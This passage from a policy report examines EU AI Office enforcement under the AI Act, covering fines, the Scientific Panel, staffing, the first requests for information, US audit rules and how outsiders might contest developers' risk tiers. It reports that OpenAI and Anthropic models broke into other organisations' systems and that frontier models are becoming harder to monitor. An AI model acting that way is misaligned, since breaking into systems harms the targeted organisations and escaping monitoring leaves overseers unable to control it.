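5. Under Article 101, it can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

The Commission doesn't have to leave fines until last. According to Mondaq, it can fine a provider for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or obstructing an evaluation. Its milder options include technical compliance dialogues with providers, which it describes as its "first tool of choice", and making a provider's offer to reduce a risk legally binding instead of imposing its own measures.

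The Commission has also drafted detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, including how it would select independent experts (Digital Watch, *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*).

The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt the AI Office to act by sending it a qualified alert. This is a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk in the EU or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The AI Office does not have to agree with the alert, but an alert can make an evaluation easier to justify. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it requested is insufficient, but that condition doesn't apply when it investigates systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert".

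The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, their main reported contribution to enforcement so far has been helping to write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, they discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations and on the Code's four specified risks.

Staffing may limit these powers more than the law does. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. If they split their time equally across ten leading companies and the four specified risks, each company would get less than one person per risk. Outside experts can help, but AI Office staff still have to supervise them and judge their results. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the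 policy group Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent requests for information to AI companies (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*; Wright, 2026, *AI Round-Up*). Mondaq gives 29 August, but that can't be right, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates the post to the weekend of 29 and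 30 August.

More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety, and about 20 got questions about copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone. Virkkunen's figures seem more likely, since they roughly add up to the total the Commission announced.

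The safety questions covered how companies protect their models, use independent external evaluators, and monitor models after release. The AI Office also sent guidance on how to carry out external evaluations. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) describes them as binding and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients.

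The July incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, were part of the background. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the AI Office had judged the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, and that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents. They may disagree because the incidents happened during testing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The argument that the Act does not apply would be weaker for a model that was already on the market, and awkward for a company to make if it has signed the Code, which covers risks during development.

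By early November, the companies had replied to the first requests and the AI Office was analysing their answers. On 6 November, the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Office asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe, which models caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to an article cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

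The companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but Virkkunen said the reports hadn't given it a full picture. She told journalists that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). These gaps are a serious weakness in a system that depends on self-reporting.

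Virkkunen said formal investigations could follow. As of early December 2026, there was no public record of the Commission restricting a named model, fining its provider or overturning its risk tier under these rules.

### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois requires large developers to commission an independent audit every year. Outside evaluators under Appendix 3.5 test the model, while an auditor mainly checks whether the company met its obligations, usually those in its own safety framework. A developer with a lenient tier could therefore pass if it followed its own rules. The audit would be better at catching a developer that skipped a promised test or released a model without the safeguards its framework required.

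California's bill AB 1405, as it stood in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol in a public register and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. The register wouldn't require developers to commission audits, and neither does SB 53. But it could help a developer in Illinois find an auditor, or help a regulator recognise a bad one.

Annual audits and a public record of misconduct would work better together. The audits create a market in which developers may prefer lenient auditors, and the record would give auditors a reason to be strict. The AI Office's proposed scores could similarly encourage strictness in the EU, as long as they also reflect the quality of an evaluator's past work.

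### Developers that have not signed the Code

The AI Office has the same powers over companies that have not signed the Code. These companies can show compliance by other appropriate methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that they compare those methods with the Code and explain any gaps. It also warns them to expect more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. When setting a fine, the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account.

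Model Reports and risk tiers come from the Code, while the Act only requires providers to evaluate their models and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, might therefore have no tier for anyone to dispute. In that case, the AI Office would first have to find out how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable.

It is less clear whether companies outside the Code need external evaluators. Virkkunen told journalists that the Act itself requires providers of very capable models to use outside experts. But a recital of the Act refers to "internal or independent external testing", which gives these companies some grounds to argue that their own tests are enough.

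### Can an outsider contest a tier?

Outsiders can most easily contest a classification by showing that the provider got the measurement wrong. In the earlier example, the model scored 72 and the company's Tier 3 started at 80. If AI Office evaluators used better elicitation and the model scored 83, it would belong in Tier 3 by the company's own rules. The company could question the test, but it couldn't dismiss the result as a difference of opinion.

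The AI Office would find it much harder to argue that the tier itself is in the wrong place. Suppose it also gets a score of 72 but thinks that Tier 3 should start at 70. With no fixed limit to point to, it would have to show that the company's reasons for choosing 80 are inadequate. It could more easily object that the company gave no reasons or left out the safety margin.

If a company puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 0.2% and a critic puts it at 2%, both figures fall within Righetti's interval of 0.15% to 13%, so the critic can't prove the company wrong. But the critic may be able to show that the company ignored a plausible route to the harm or relied on tests of an older model. Such objections to the process can change the estimate, because a company that adds a missing scenario has to recalculate the risk.

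Under Article 93, the AI Office can require safeguards if its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about the risk itself. It doesn't first have to prove that the company chose the wrong tier, because the article doesn't mention tiers. This is probably the strongest check on a developer's classification, but it depends on the AI Office having the staff to run a convincing evaluation.

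Other outsiders have to persuade the AI Office to act. Companies that build products on a model have a right to complain about its provider, and the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A whistleblower may know that a company weakened a test, but most other people see only what the provider publishes. thezvi could dispute Anthropic's conclusion about the pace of its AI research because Anthropic also published an estimate with a confidence interval.

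An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, objects that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. The standard evaluation summary that Christoph proposes would help by stating which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they elicited its capabilities and what the known limitations were. An outsider could then at least judge whether a low score reflected the model's limited capabilities or an inadequate test.

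The AI Office has moved somewhat closer to reviewing the substance of developers' risk classifications. In November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they had changed in their risk assessments in response to incidents in which their models broke into real organisations. A company that changed nothing would have to explain why its earlier estimates still hold.
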